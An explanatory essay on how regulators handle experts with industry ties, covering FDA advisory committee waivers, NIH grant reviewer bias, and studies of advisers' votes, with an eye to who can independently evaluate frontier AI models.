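# When nearly every expert has industry ties: lessons for AI evaluation from drug, audit and court practice

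## Why experts without ties are scarce

Governments, courts and investors often rely on outside experts to judge a company's product or its accounts. In a large profession they can usually find someone with no stake in the answer, but in a small specialist field they often cannot, because most people able to judge the product have worked for the company that makes it, taken its money or owned its shares. Drug regulators, audit regulators and judges who hear expert witnesses have dealt with this problem for decades. It now also arises in the evaluation of advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

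A tie is any financial or professional link between an expert and a company whose product or conduct is being judged, such as a salary, consulting fees, a research grant, shares or a former job. A tie becomes a conflict of interest when it gives the expert a personal stake in the outcome. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a chapter of a 2009 report on medicine, defines a conflict as "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" that a secondary interest will unduly influence judgment about a primary one. The primary interest is the purpose of the work, such as the welfare of patients. The secondary interest may be money, promotion, recognition or a favour to a friend.

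A conflict exists under this definition whether or not it changes anyone's mind. Experts sometimes object that a fee would never sway them, and ask others to look at their record or the quality of the decision. The National Academies reply that outsiders cannot reliably establish motives, and that people competent to check a decision may be able to do so only after the damage has occurred. They add that small gifts may influence people's decisions, perhaps without their knowing it.

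Most rules deal with financial conflicts of interest. Money is easier to count than ambition and is the main way companies exert influence, though it does not necessarily corrupt more. Two other kinds of tie or attachment also matter, and financial rules tend to miss them. An appearance issue is a tie that falls short of a legal conflict but could make a reasonable observer doubt the expert's impartiality. For example, an engineer who left the company some years ago and sold her shares may have no stake in the verdict but still seem partial to the company. An intellectual commitment is an expert's attachment to a theory, method or research area she has built her career on, and it can distort her judgment even when no company is involved.

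### How a small field acquires its ties

Experts tend to get their knowledge and their industry ties from the same companies. A company that makes a complex product wants advice from the people who understand it best, so it hires them or pays them as consultants. It also controls much of the data and equipment an outsider would need to study the product, as well as access to it before it goes on sale. Physicians, for example, learn about a new drug by running trials of it, which the manufacturer usually pays for. A physician who declines all such work stays independent but knows less about the drug.

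Some experts without ties do good work from public data or bring useful methods from neighbouring disciplines. But a regulator who favours experts without ties will, on average, get people who know the product less well. The problem gets worse as the number of companies falls, since a single consultant can then have ties to most of the industry.

The companies that train the most capable AI models (developers) decide who may examine those models and in what form, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026). Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues write in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that much of the expertise and data needed for evaluations is in the private sector. Many specialists also own shares in a developer. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that excluding all such shareholders could leave too few auditors, and Charnock, Williams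 and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, consider it impractical to exclude everyone who has ever had ties to a developer.

### Three responses

An authority can exclude experts with industry ties by refusing to appoint them, requiring recusal (withdrawal from a particular matter) or imposing a cooling-off period (a fixed time between working for a company and judging it). The authority then loses access to what those experts know.

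Instead of excluding experts with industry ties, a panel can admit them with limits. The usual methods are public disclosure of the tie, a waiver (official permission to take part despite a conflict) and a reduced role, in which the expert answers questions but does not vote. The panel keeps their knowledge, but some of the risk of bias remains, along with the public's reasons for suspicion.

The remaining option is to use the same experts but change who selects and pays them. A judge can appoint an expert witness whom one of the parties would otherwise have hired, and a regulator can assign an auditor whom the company would otherwise have picked. This removes the incentive to please a client in the hope of being hired again, but not ties such as shares the expert already owns or a career spent in the company's laboratories.

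### Bias and error in one sum

How much knowledge is worth how much bias? A standard result in statistics puts the two on one scale. Suppose an expert has to estimate a number whose true value is *t*, such as the rate at which a drug causes a side effect. Her estimate is *t + b + e*. Here *b* is her bias, the amount by which she leans in one direction on average, and *e* is a random mistake that averages zero and has standard deviation *s*. Her error is *b + e*, and the average of its square is

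*b² + 2b × (average of e) + (average of e²) = b² + s²*.

The middle term is zero because the random mistakes average to zero. Expected squared error is therefore squared bias plus variance (the standard deviation squared).

In an invented example, a specialist with a tie gives estimates with a standard deviation of 4 and a bias of 6 in the company's favour, so her expected squared error is 16 + 36 = 52. A generalist without ties gives estimates with a standard deviation of 10 and no bias, so the expected squared error is 100. If the authority can consult only one of them, it should choose the specialist despite her bias.

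The answer changes for a panel, because averaging several experts' judgments partly cancels their independent errors. The variance of the average is then one expert's variance divided by the number of experts. Averaging does not reduce a shared bias, so if every specialist leans 6 towards the company, their average does too. The last column of the table covers generalists who share half of their variance.

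| Experts on the panel | Specialists with a shared bias | Generalists with independent mistakes | Generalists with half their variance in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 44 | 50 | 75 |
| 3 | 41.3 | 33.3 | 66.7 |
| Very many | 36 | close to 0 | 50 |

Two specialists still narrowly beat two generalists, but three generalists beat any number of specialists, because averaging cannot bring the specialists' error below 36. On these figures, a regulator should exclude everyone with a tie if it can recruit three competent outsiders, but not if it can recruit only two.

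The generalists' advantage depends on their making different mistakes. Outsiders who have all read the same published papers, and have never seen the company's internal data, are likely to make the same mistakes. Their common ignorance acts like a shared bias of unknown direction, which averaging does not reduce. If just 12 of the generalists' 100 units of variance are common to all of them, a panel of three scores 12 + 88/3 = 41.3, the same as the specialists. At 36 units or more, generalists do worse than an equal number of specialists, whatever the panel size. Discussion can produce the same effect if one confident member persuades the rest before they have formed their own views.

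Biases can also cancel. If one of the two specialists is replaced by another who has a tie to a rival company and leans 6 the other way, the average bias is zero and the expected squared error falls to 16/2 = 8, far below anything else available to a panel of two. Even if the rival's consultant leans by only 2, the error is just 12. An expert who consults for both firms may have little reason to favour either, and researchers who study the votes of drug advisers separately count exclusive ties, which are ties to the company under review and to none of its competitors. But on a question where the whole industry gains from a lenient answer, such as how much testing to require, rivals' consultants will lean the same way and their biases will not cancel.

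A bias of known size would be harmless, because the authority could subtract it from the expert's estimate. Disclosure seldom makes this possible, since it shows that a tie exists and perhaps how much money it was worth, but not how far it moved the estimate.

### What grant reviewers at the National Institutes of Health did

Experts' bias and precision are hard to measure because the right answer to the question they were asked often never becomes known. The economist Danielle Li found a setting where both can be estimated. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, distributes most of its grants on the advice of committees of working scientists. A reviewer who works in an applicant's area can judge the proposal better, but may also want that area to win funding.

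*Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li 2013) models a committee that wants to fund an application only if its expected quality exceeds a threshold *U*. A reviewer from the applicant's area judges quality more accurately but gains a private benefit *B* if the application is funded, so she recommends everything above *U − B*. The committee cannot tell which of the applications she recommends are above *U* and which fall between *U − B* and *U*, but it still does best to follow her advice while *B* is small. Past a certain level of bias, her advice is worth nothing and the committee ignores it.

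Bias raises the chances of every application from the reviewer's area, good or bad, while expertise makes funding depend more closely on quality, which helps strong applicants and hurts weak ones. Because of this difference, Li could estimate the two effects separately in one regression. The coefficient on having a related reviewer measures bias, and the coefficient on that relation multiplied by the application's quality measures expertise.

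The data cover 93,558 applications for the R01, the NIH's main research grant, from 1992 to 2005. Li counted a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Measuring quality was harder because most applications fail, and a rejected project leaves no grant record to follow. But R01 applicants usually describe research that is already far advanced, and they often publish it even without the money. Li matched application titles to articles the same scientist published within a year of the review, too soon for the grant to have paid for them, and counted later citations to those articles. As a check, she compared funded and unfunded applications with similar scores, which exist because the NIH's institutes have different budgets. Their measured quality did not differ systematically, so the grants probably did not inflate the measure.

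Reviewers, like everyone else, cite good scientists more often, so in a raw comparison merit would look like favour. NIH committees have permanent members, who serve four-year terms, and temporary members. The two groups have similar scientific records, but permanent members assess more applications and have more influence. Li therefore compared applicants considered at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of reviewers, but by different numbers of permanent members.

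Each additional related permanent member raised an applicant's chance of funding by 0.7 percentage points, or 3.1 percent. In the regression that separates bias from expertise, bias accounted for about 0.5 points, roughly what an applicant would gain from a quarter of a standard deviation in quality. Related members also brought expertise, since committees responded over 50 percent more strongly to differences in quality when a permanent member worked in the applicant's area. Li then simulated the decisions committees would have made if they had treated related applicants as unrelated, which removes both the bias and the expertise. In the simulation, about 2,500 applications changed status, and the funded projects as a group produced two to three percent fewer citations and publications.

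These figures come from a 2013 draft. The journal version, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li 2017), reports a result in the same direction but words it more cautiously, saying that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harm from bias. The American Economic Association's summary of the published study, *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), puts the loss from excluding closely linked reviewers at around 3 percent.

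The study measures merit by citations, so it could mistake insight for bias if reviewers favour their own area because they can spot good work there that the wider field undervalues. Li answers that such behaviour should weaken the link between citations and funding for related applicants, whereas the link grew stronger. This is a fair reply, though it cannot show that citations capture everything a funder should want. The study also takes the pool of applicants as given. Love, in *When the Experts Are Biased*, quotes Li as saying that scientists who expect unfair treatment may, over time, put less effort into their research and applications.

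Experts don't always favour their own area. Krisch, in *Tough Crowd*, describes research in which the harshest critiques often came from the reviewers who knew a field best. Both the direction and the size of this bias may have to be measured separately in each setting.

Li's findings are hard to apply to a regulator choosing advisers on a company's product, mainly because they concern a different kind of tie. NIH rules already barred applicants' coauthors, advisers and colleagues from the discussion and the vote, so Li was measuring intellectual commitment, and her data don't cover fees or shares. The average applicant in her sample also had a link to two reviewers in a meeting of about thirty, so unrelated colleagues diluted any favour those two showed. A panel of three consultants to the same manufacturer has no unrelated members to do this.

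## FDA waivers for drug advisers

The conflict-of-interest rules at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) mainly concern shares and consulting fees, the ties that Li's data left out. The FDA decides which drugs and medical devices companies may sell in the US. It has more than 30 advisory committees, panels of outside experts who discuss a product in public and often vote on it. The FDA makes the final decision. An adviser with a financial conflict must stay out of the meeting unless the agency grants a waiver. From 2007, Congress and the FDA made waivers much harder to get, and the results give some idea of what a regulator gains and loses by being strict.

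### How an adviser gets a waiver

In January 2025 an FDA committee on pain drugs met to discuss an injection for leg pain from a herniated disc. One member owned shares in two competing firms, worth between $25,000 and $50,000 in total. *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the case and the rules that applied.

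Most advisers start as nominees. Professional societies, advocacy groups and serving members can nominate experts, who can also nominate themselves. FDA staff review each nominee's qualifications and financial interests and may reject people with too many potential conflicts, according to the Searle Civil Justice Institute's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2013). A standing member serves for up to four years, while a temporary member joins for a single meeting. Advisers from outside government generally become special government employees, a category for people who work for the government, paid or unpaid, for no more than 130 days a year. The criminal law on conflicts of interest then applies to them as it does to full-time officials.

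Before each meeting, the adviser fills in Form 3410, a confidential financial disclosure report. She lists any shares, jobs, consulting work, grants and contracts connected with the topic, along with the financial interests of her spouse and dependent children. She reports speaking, writing and expert-witness work only from the past 12 months. FDA officials told GAO that they rely on what advisers report and do not check other sources, which they consider unreliable or not directly relevant.

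Staff then compare the form with the law. Section 208(a) of title 18 of the U.S. Code makes it a crime for a government employee to take part in a "particular matter" in which she knows she has a financial interest. Giving advice counts as taking part. Her financial interests include those of her spouse, minor children, business partners, employer and any company with which she is discussing a job. Under FDA guidance (2008), the outcome must affect the interest directly and predictably, but the amount at stake makes no difference. The interest must also be current, so a consulting contract that ended last year does not disqualify an adviser under this law.

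The Office of Government Ethics exempts some interests as too small or remote to matter, such as diversified mutual funds and small holdings of shares. If an adviser has an interest that no exemption covers, the FDA must either recuse her or grant a waiver. To grant one under section 208(b)(3), the official responsible for her appointment must certify in writing that the need for her services "outweighs the potential for a conflict of interest". Section 208(b)(1) also allows a waiver if the interest is too insubstantial to be likely to affect the integrity of her work.

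In the disc injection case, the FDA decided that the committee needed the member's expertise. It also decided that the shares, which made up less than 5 percent of the member's investments outside real estate, were not substantial enough to affect the advice. An official making such a decision weighs knowledge against bias, as in the previous section's calculation, but has no figures for either.

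The agency must publish a waiver at least 15 days before the meeting, along with the type and size of the interest and the reasons for the decision. It posted this waiver 18 days ahead, and officials explained it when the meeting opened.

An adviser with no disqualifying interest still needs a separate authorisation if she has an appearance issue, such as a close relationship with someone at the company or a paid role that ended more than a year ago. To grant it, the FDA must find that the government's interest in her participation outweighs the concern that a reasonable person might question her impartiality. The FDA does not publish these authorisations. Its officials told GAO that federal ethics regulations generally forbid doing so.

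The public can therefore remain unaware of ties it would want to know about. Ten advisers with financial ties to Abbott took part in a meeting on the company's TriClip heart device, according to the Federation of American Scientists, which interviewed 30 current and former advisers in 2024. The public did not know of those ties when the FDA approved the device.

Many committees also include industry representatives, who are exempt from all of these rules. Federal law requires certain drug committees to include a representative of manufacturers who is not directly affected by the matter under discussion. Her job is to argue the industry's case, so the FDA does not appoint her as a special government employee, and she needs no waiver because she is not expected to be impartial. She cannot vote, but the other members can use her knowledge while allowing for her point of view. In 2025 the FDA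 announced that it would remove such representatives where the law allowed.

### Stricter rules from 2007

Pressure for stricter rules grew after the painkiller Vioxx left the market in 2004. According to the Searle Civil Justice Institute, critics objected that four of the six advisers on the committee that recommended the drug in 1999 had received waivers. A 2005 proposal in the House of Representatives to ban all advisers with conflicts failed, but in 2007 Congress passed the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act. The Act allowed a waiver only where a committee needed an adviser's "essential expertise", and it capped the number of waivers.

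The cap on FDA waivers fell every year, from 95 percent of the 2007 rate in fiscal year 2008 to 75 percent in 2012. Margaret Hamburg, then the FDA's commissioner, said the 2010 cap was about 13 percent of members taking part in meetings. That cap was 85 percent of the 2007 rate, so the 2007 rate must have been roughly 15 percent.

The FDA's August 2008 guidance was stricter than the law required. An adviser would not normally get a waiver, however much the committee needed her, if she, her spouse and her minor children together had more than $50,000 in current interests in the affected companies. The earlier limit was $100,000. The guidance also ruled out waivers for anyone leading a company-funded trial of the product under review, or of a competing product for the same condition, even though these people are likely to know the product best.

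For other advisers with conflicts, staff had to show that they could not feasibly get the expertise elsewhere. The adviser did not have to be irreplaceable, but inconvenience to the committee was not enough. In most cases the FDA expected staff to document a search for an equally qualified person with fewer conflicts.

Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, told Congress in 2011 that the agency was struggling to recruit qualified people and had delayed some meetings as a result. A coalition of 80 patient groups lobbied for looser conflict-of-interest rules. The Project On Government Oversight (2011), a watchdog group, disputed Woodcock's account in a letter to Commissioner Hamburg. It pointed out that the FDA was granting waivers to fewer than 5 percent of participants, far below the cap, and that the share of vacant committee seats had fallen from 33 percent in 2009 to 23 percent.

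The unused waivers show that the cap itself was not keeping experts out, but recruiting may still have been hard. FDA staff applied the $50,000 ceiling and the expertise test before the cap, so experts they turned away at those steps never used up a waiver. Hamburg had also told staff in 2010 to "search far and wide" for advisers without conflicts, which probably discouraged waiver requests. The fall in vacancies is better evidence for the watchdog's view, but it doesn't show how much the new advisers knew.

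Both sides cited the same survey of academic researchers. The Project On Government Oversight stressed that almost half of them had no relationship with industry. The Searle institute, whose board of overseers included lawyers from Pfizer and GlaxoSmithKline, stressed that those with industry relationships published more top research articles. Both findings can be true, because there may be plenty of experts without ties who are, on average, less prominent in research.

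Congress removed the cap in 2012 through the Food and Drug Administration Safety and Innovation Act, but waivers remained rare. In each fiscal year from 2015 to 2024, fewer than 4 percent of participants had one, and in some years none did. This suggests that the cap was not the main cause of the decline in waivers after 2008, which research reviewed by GAO had linked to the 2007 Act. The FDA's own guidance, which was stricter and stayed in place until 2019, is a more likely explanation. Several rules changed at about the same time, so this history is not enough to determine how much each contributed.

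### A search for advisers without conflicts

The FDA had already paid a contractor to find out whether equally expert advisers without conflicts were available. *Measuring Conflict of Interest and Expertise on FDA Advisory Committees* (Ackerley, Eyraud and Mazzotta, 2007) covers 124 standing members who attended 16 meetings between December 2005 and October 2006. Of these members, 32 had received waivers.

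The contractors scored each member on years of experience, years of clinical work, number of publications and h-index. A scientist has an h-index of 20 if 20 of her papers have at least 20 citations each. The contractors rescaled each measure so that the lowest member got 0 and the highest got 1, then averaged the four. Members with waivers averaged 0.40 and the rest 0.31. This gap is large, since a member would have needed about 260 more publications or 14 more years of experience to close it on a single measure.

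The value of an adviser's financial interest had almost no relation to her expertise score. About a sixth of the conflicts were worth more than $50,000, and the advisers who held them were no more expert than those with smaller ones. A dollar ceiling would therefore have excluded some experts, but not especially the best. Most of the conflicts involved competitors of the company whose product was under review, so they could have made an adviser too harsh as easily as too lenient.

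The contractors next took the four meetings with the most waivers and looked for people who could have replaced the 17 members with waivers. In about 88 hours they found 70 candidates, with an average score of 0.54. The FDA then looked for conflict-of-interest statements in the candidates' published papers. Thirty had declared no conflicts, 32 had disclosed financial conflicts and five had indirect ones, such as company support for their research. It found no information on the other three. In principle, the 30 could have replaced the members with waivers in every field except pharmacology.

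Ackerley and colleagues nevertheless called the prospect of conflict-free committees "speculative" and warned of higher costs and delays. Consumer groups took the same results as proof that the FDA was overlooking better candidates. The Center for Science in the Public Interest argued in a press release, *Despite Official Spin, Report Shows FDA Can Easily Find Experts Without Conflicts*, that the candidates without conflicts were easy to identify and more qualified than the advisers the agency had chosen.

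The candidates' high scores are weaker evidence than the consumer groups thought. The contractors searched for heavily published researchers, mostly with scores of at least 0.40, and the score measures general eminence, not knowledge of a particular drug. The contractors also did not ask any of the candidates whether they would serve.

The declarations were unreliable too. When the FDA ran the same check on the 17 members with waivers, it found direct or indirect conflicts for only 13. Three of the other four had declared in print that they had no conflicts.

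If this error rate also applied to the candidates, the 37 conflicts found among them imply about 48 in all (37 × 17/13), which leaves about 22 candidates without any. The number eligible for a given meeting could be higher, because a tie disclosed in a paper may be unrelated to the companies on the agenda. So there were probably enough people to fill 17 seats if most of them agreed to serve, but they were unevenly spread across specialties. Even before this correction, the search had produced ten neurologists for five seats but only one candidate each in endocrinology, clinical pharmacology and lung disease. In those three fields, one refusal or undisclosed consulting contract would have left the FDA with only the member who had the waiver.

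The FDA's own recruiting may have made the shortage worse. FDA officials whom GAO interviewed generally considered word of mouth the best way to find advisers, though it could bring in only a limited number of nominations. GAO's 2008 report, *FDA Advisory Committees*, concluded that wider outreach might have eased the problem.

### One waiver in 496 invitations

The two committees that review opioids held 17 meetings between June 2018 and May 2025, including the one on the disc injection. The FDA sent members 496 invitations, about 29 per meeting. GAO found that 15 ended in recusal, either by the agency's decision or the member's own. The FDA granted seven appearance authorisations and one waiver. GAO also gives figures for the drug centre's 17 other committees, up to the end of fiscal year 2024.

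| Committees | Meetings | Invitations | Recusals | Waivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opioid-related | 17 | 496 | 15 (3.0%) | 1 (0.2%) |
| All other drug committees | 107 | 2,566 | 123 (4.8%) | 51 (2.0%) |
| Cancer drugs only (included in the row above) | 26 | 673 | 57 (8.5%) | 24 (3.6%) |

GAO describes the opioid results as comparable to those of other committees. This is fair for recusals, but waivers were ten times as common on the other committees, at one in about 50 invitations. The cancer committee alone accounts for nearly half of both the waivers and the recusals on those other committees, so how hard it is to find advisers without conflicts seems to vary a good deal between specialties.

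The FDA granted only one waiver in 496 invitations, so there are at least enough experts without conflicts to fill most of the seats. This doesn't show that such experts are plentiful, because the count starts only when the FDA invites someone. Staff may already have rejected nominees because of their ties or passed over members they knew to have conflicts, and other experts may never have applied. The figures don't count any of these people as recusals.

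Of the advisers the Federation of American Scientists interviewed, 82 percent accepted the need for conflict checks but found them too demanding, mainly because of repetitive paperwork. Some had left the process as a result.

A low waiver rate could mean that the FDA had many equally good advisers without conflicts, or that it settled for less expert ones. To find out which, someone would have to score today's advisers against the missing experts, much as the contractors did in 2007. GAO counted waivers and recusals but did not measure expertise.

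An adviser without a waiver may still have ties to industry. She may have consulted for the manufacturer for years and stopped shortly before the meeting, in which case she needs at most an appearance authorisation. The FDA granted 123 of these across all its committees in fiscal years 2018 to 2024.

The committees can also hear from experts with ties without making them members. The FDA invites guest speakers to present evidence, and they must disclose their interests but need no formal waiver. Of the 22 guest speakers at the opioid meetings, 15 made statements about their financial interests, which included consulting fees from drug companies. Guest speakers may provide some of the knowledge that a committee loses through strict membership rules.

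Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the FDA makes these choices, because it no longer publishes its method for deciding who has a financial conflict. The 2012 Act required the agency to issue guidance on how it reviews disclosed interests that do not legally disqualify an adviser. In 2019 the FDA withdrew its 2008 guidance, intending to update it. Officials told GAO in July 2025 that a draft was under review, but the agency had not published a replacement by March 2026.

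GAO recommended that the FDA set a timetable and, in the meantime, post the criteria it uses. The Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the FDA, agreed. Until the FDA acts, an expert with $60,000 in a drug company's shares has no current guidance on whether the old $50,000 ceiling still applies.

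## How FDA advisers with industry ties vote

Strict waiver rules make sense only if industry ties change the advice a committee gives. Researchers have tested whether they do by comparing the votes of FDA advisers with and without ties. Much of the public concern about these ties goes back to a single meeting.

### The 2005 painkiller panel

In February 2005, an FDA panel with 32 voting members spent three days reviewing the safety of COX-2 inhibitors, the class of painkillers that includes Vioxx. The panel concluded that all three drugs posed risks to the heart and blood vessels. It still voted to keep Pfizer's Celebrex (31 to 1) and Bextra (17 to 13, with two abstentions) on the market and to let Merck's Vioxx return (17 to 15), according to California Healthline's *10 Members of FDA Advisory Committee on COX-2 Inhibitors Had Past Ties*.

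Medical journals and other public records showed that ten of the 32 FDA advisers on the panel had done work for Merck, Pfizer or Novartis, which was applying to sell a similar drug. CBS News reported that these ten voted 9 to 1 to keep Bextra on the market and 9 to 1 to let Vioxx return. Without them, the panel would have voted 12 to 8 to withdraw Bextra and 14 to 8 to keep Vioxx off the market.

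Chance is an unlikely explanation. Ten members picked at random from the 32 would include nine or more Vioxx supporters less than 1 percent of the time. But the ten may have thought well of these drugs before any company hired them, and companies may prefer consultants who already hold that view. In that case they would have voted the same way without the money. The panel also attracted attention because its votes were close and the drugs were notorious, so its result is not evidence of how often ties decide a vote.

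### Small differences in ordinary meetings

*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie and colleagues, 2006) uses a more typical sample, the transcripts of 221 meetings of the FDA's drug committees from 2001 to 2004. Lurie worked at Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, at the time. At 73 percent of the meetings, at least one adviser disclosed a conflict. At 76 meetings, the committee took a yes-or-no vote on a specific drug.

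The researchers compared each adviser with colleagues who had heard the same evidence. For each meeting, they divided the share of advisers with ties who voted for the drug by the share of advisers without ties who did. A value of 1 for this ratio, called a relative risk, means that both groups supported the drug at the same rate. They then combined the ratios across meetings, leaving out unanimous votes and meetings without conflicts because these cannot show a difference between the groups.

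The FDA paid a contractor to extend the study to medical devices and biological products such as vaccines, and to include meetings up to early 2008. *Financial Conflict-of-Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings* (Ackerley, Eyraud and colleagues, 2009) covers 172 meetings, including 74 of Lurie's 76. The table gives the relative risks from both studies, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

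| Company the adviser had a tie to | Lurie and colleagues, 2001–2004 | Ackerley and colleagues, 2001–2008 |
|---|---|---|
| The sponsor (the company whose product was under review) | 0.74 (0.39–1.39) | 0.85 (0.66–1.10) |
| A competitor | 1.20 (1.12–1.28) | 1.13 (0.98–1.29) |
| Either | 1.10 (1.03–1.17) | 1.07 (0.95–1.21) |

In Lurie's data, advisers with any industry tie were about 10 percent more likely to vote for the drug than those without one. In the larger sample they were 7 percent more likely, but the confidence interval includes no difference.

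Advisers with ties to a competitor, rather than the sponsor, were more likely to support the sponsor's drug, which is the reverse of what a simple theory of financial bias predicts. A second test in each study simulated how advisers with ties would have voted if they had behaved like their colleagues, and it gave the same result. Ackerley and colleagues counted 95 favourable votes from advisers with ties to competitors, against an expected 82.5.

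The FDA concluded from Lurie's results that advisers tend to vote against their financial interests, so those interests do not taint the committees' votes. Lurie and colleagues gave other explanations. Their figure for ties to sponsors came from only 11 meetings, too few to detect anything but a very large effect. The FDA may also have screened out the advisers with the most serious ties to sponsors. And a tie to any drug company may indicate a generally favourable attitude to the industry. If so, adding a competitor's consultant to a panel would not cancel the bias of the sponsor's consultant, even though it did in the earlier arithmetic.

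Both studies also recalculated the votes without the advisers who had ties. In Lurie's sample, the margin would have been less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at eight, but the result would never have changed. The smaller margins at the 31 meetings don't necessarily show bias, because many of the votes were unanimous and removing anyone from a 12–0 vote shrinks the margin. When Ackerley and colleagues left out unanimous votes, excluding advisers with ties to the sponsor lowered the margin at 19 meetings and raised it at 18.

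In the larger sample, excluding every adviser with an industry tie would have changed the result at seven of 139 meetings, mostly by creating or breaking an even split. The only product to go from a favourable vote to an unfavourable one would have been the FluMist vaccine for children aged one to four, which had passed by 9 to 6.

### Exclusive ties

Neither study separated advisers who worked only for the sponsor from those who also worked for its competitors. The economist Genevieve Pham-Kanter made this distinction in *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014), which analysed a much larger sample of 15,739 votes on 1,168 questions, cast by 1,379 advisers at 379 drug committee meetings from 1997 to 2011.

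She reported her results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. On the painkiller panel, members with ties voted 9 to 1 for Vioxx, which gives odds of 9. The rest voted 8 to 14, which gives odds of 0.57. The odds ratio is 9/0.57, or about 16. An odds ratio of 1 would mean that the groups voted alike.

Advisers with ties only to the sponsor had 1.49 times the odds of voting for the sponsor, compared with advisers without ties. Those who sat on an advisory board only for the sponsor had 4.97 times the odds. Advisers with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors had 1.16 times the odds, which was not a statistically significant difference from advisers without ties.

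What an odds ratio means for an adviser's vote depends on how likely she was to support the product anyway:

| Chance of a favourable vote without a tie | With an exclusive tie (odds ratio 1.49) | With a seat on the sponsor's advisory board only (odds ratio 4.97) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 39% | 68% |
| 50% | 60% | 83% |
| 80% | 86% | 95% |

Pham-Kanter, who now publishes as Genevieve Kanter, later gave figures close to those in the middle row at a conference, according to AJMC's *ISPOR Panelists Ask Can the FDA Advisory Committee Process Be Strengthened*. She put the overall effect of a tie to the sponsor at about 10 percentage points and described a rise from 50 to 85 percent for advisory board members and part-owners.

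Advisers who owned part of the sponsor, sat on its steering committee or gave paid talks for it also tended to vote more favourably when they had ties only to the sponsor. Advisers who took speaking or similar fees from both the sponsor and its competitors were less likely to support the sponsor than advisers without ties, according to *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?*, a press release from The Milbank Quarterly, which published the study.

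The study supports a rule against exclusive ties more strongly than an exemption for mixed ones. Pham-Kanter's p-values imply a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 1.04 to 2.1 for exclusive ties and 0.8 to 1.75 for mixed ties. These ranges overlap so much that the difference between them could easily be due to chance. Advisers with mixed ties may be unbiased, or may lean towards the sponsor almost as much as those with exclusive ties. The estimate for advisory boards is further from 1 but very imprecise, with an interval of about 1.6 to 15.

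Pham-Kanter used multivariable logit models, so the odds ratio for a tie compares the odds of a favourable vote for advisers with and without that tie who are alike on the other characteristics in the model. But the ties were not randomly assigned, and the models cannot adjust for unrecorded characteristics, such as an adviser's opinion of a drug before its maker hired her. Pham-Kanter told Relias Media that advisers with several ties might be less dependent on any one company, or might have more expertise or be more sceptical to begin with. The results therefore show an association between exclusive ties and favourable votes, but not how much of it the ties caused.

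She also warned that advisers could game a rule based on her findings. An adviser with an exclusive tie who feared scrutiny could take on work for a second company to look like the experts with mixed ties, and might remain just as biased towards the first.

These studies cover only the advisers whom the FDA allowed to vote. In *Testimony of Peter Lurie, MD, MPH* (2024), Lurie compared this to judging a sieve by what slips through it. He suspected that the conflicts behind recusals were worse than the ones the FDA waived. If so, the studies understate how much industry ties would affect votes if the FDA stopped screening advisers. While working at the FDA, Lurie also helped study "appearance issues", which are ties that could make an adviser seem biased. He and his colleagues found no association between these ties and votes at meetings from 2008 to 2014, but their sample was too small to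 rule out a modest one.

### Ties and expertise together

If companies hire the best experts, comparing the votes of advisers with and without ties mixes the effect of the tie with the effect of expertise. Cooper and Golec (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, found a weak positive relation between conflicts and votes for approval under the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict, but a negative one under a broader definition. Advisers' characteristics, including their expertise, predicted votes better than conflicts did.

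GAO's waiver figures could not show whether the FDA lost expertise when it stopped granting waivers, but Cooper and Golec found that the average expertise of committee members dropped sharply after the 2007 Act. Members also became more likely to vote for approval, although Congress had wanted committees that were less friendly to industry. Comparing the years before and after a law can't isolate its effect, since the drugs the committees reviewed may have changed too. Still, the drop in expertise suggests that the FDA did not replace experts who had ties with equally good ones who had none.

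In *Experts and Financial Ties*, Kyle and Camara tried to estimate each adviser's skill and bias separately, much as Li had done for grant reviewers. They identified ties from government records and disclosures in advisers' scientific papers. Advisers with ties published more and won more NIH grants. Kyle and Camara estimated that advisers with ties were both more skilled and more inclined to vote for the drug, but that removing the ties would have changed votes only slightly.

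It is harder to tell whether advisers with ties vote correctly. In a 2015 report for the Searle institute, Golec and Cooper used the FDA's final decision as a benchmark. Advisers with conflicts were about 40 percent less likely than others to disagree with a decision to approve a drug. This is weak evidence of better judgment, because an adviser who voted for every drug would never disagree with an approval. The FDA also sees the committee's vote before it decides, so the benchmark is not independent of the votes.

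Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand (2026), in *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, systematically reviewed 18 studies published between 2006 and 2022. They judged the evidence linking industry ties to members' votes to be mixed, with some studies finding no significant association. Part of the disagreement probably comes from how researchers count ties. If a study groups a seat on the sponsor's advisory board with a small grant from a competitor, it will tend to hide any large effect of the board seat. On the available evidence, the average tie that passes FDA screening has at most a modest effect on votes, while a close and exclusive tie may have a large effect.

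### Public speakers and patient representatives

The review found a much more consistent pattern among members of the public who speak at the meetings. In every study that tested this, speakers with a financial conflict were more likely to support the product, with odds ratios from 3.0 to 6.1.

*Those with Positive Experiences or Conflicts of Interest Dominate FDA Drug Advisory Meetings*, a later Mass General Brigham study of 161 drug meetings from 2015 to 2023, found a smaller gap. Speakers with a conflict were 11 percent more likely to support the drug than those who reported none, an odds ratio of about 2. Overall, 82 percent of the 1,481 testimonies supported approval. Support was 99 percent among patients and relatives with personal experience of the drug. Among public health advocates from organisations not devoted to a particular disease, 72 percent of testimonies opposed approval.

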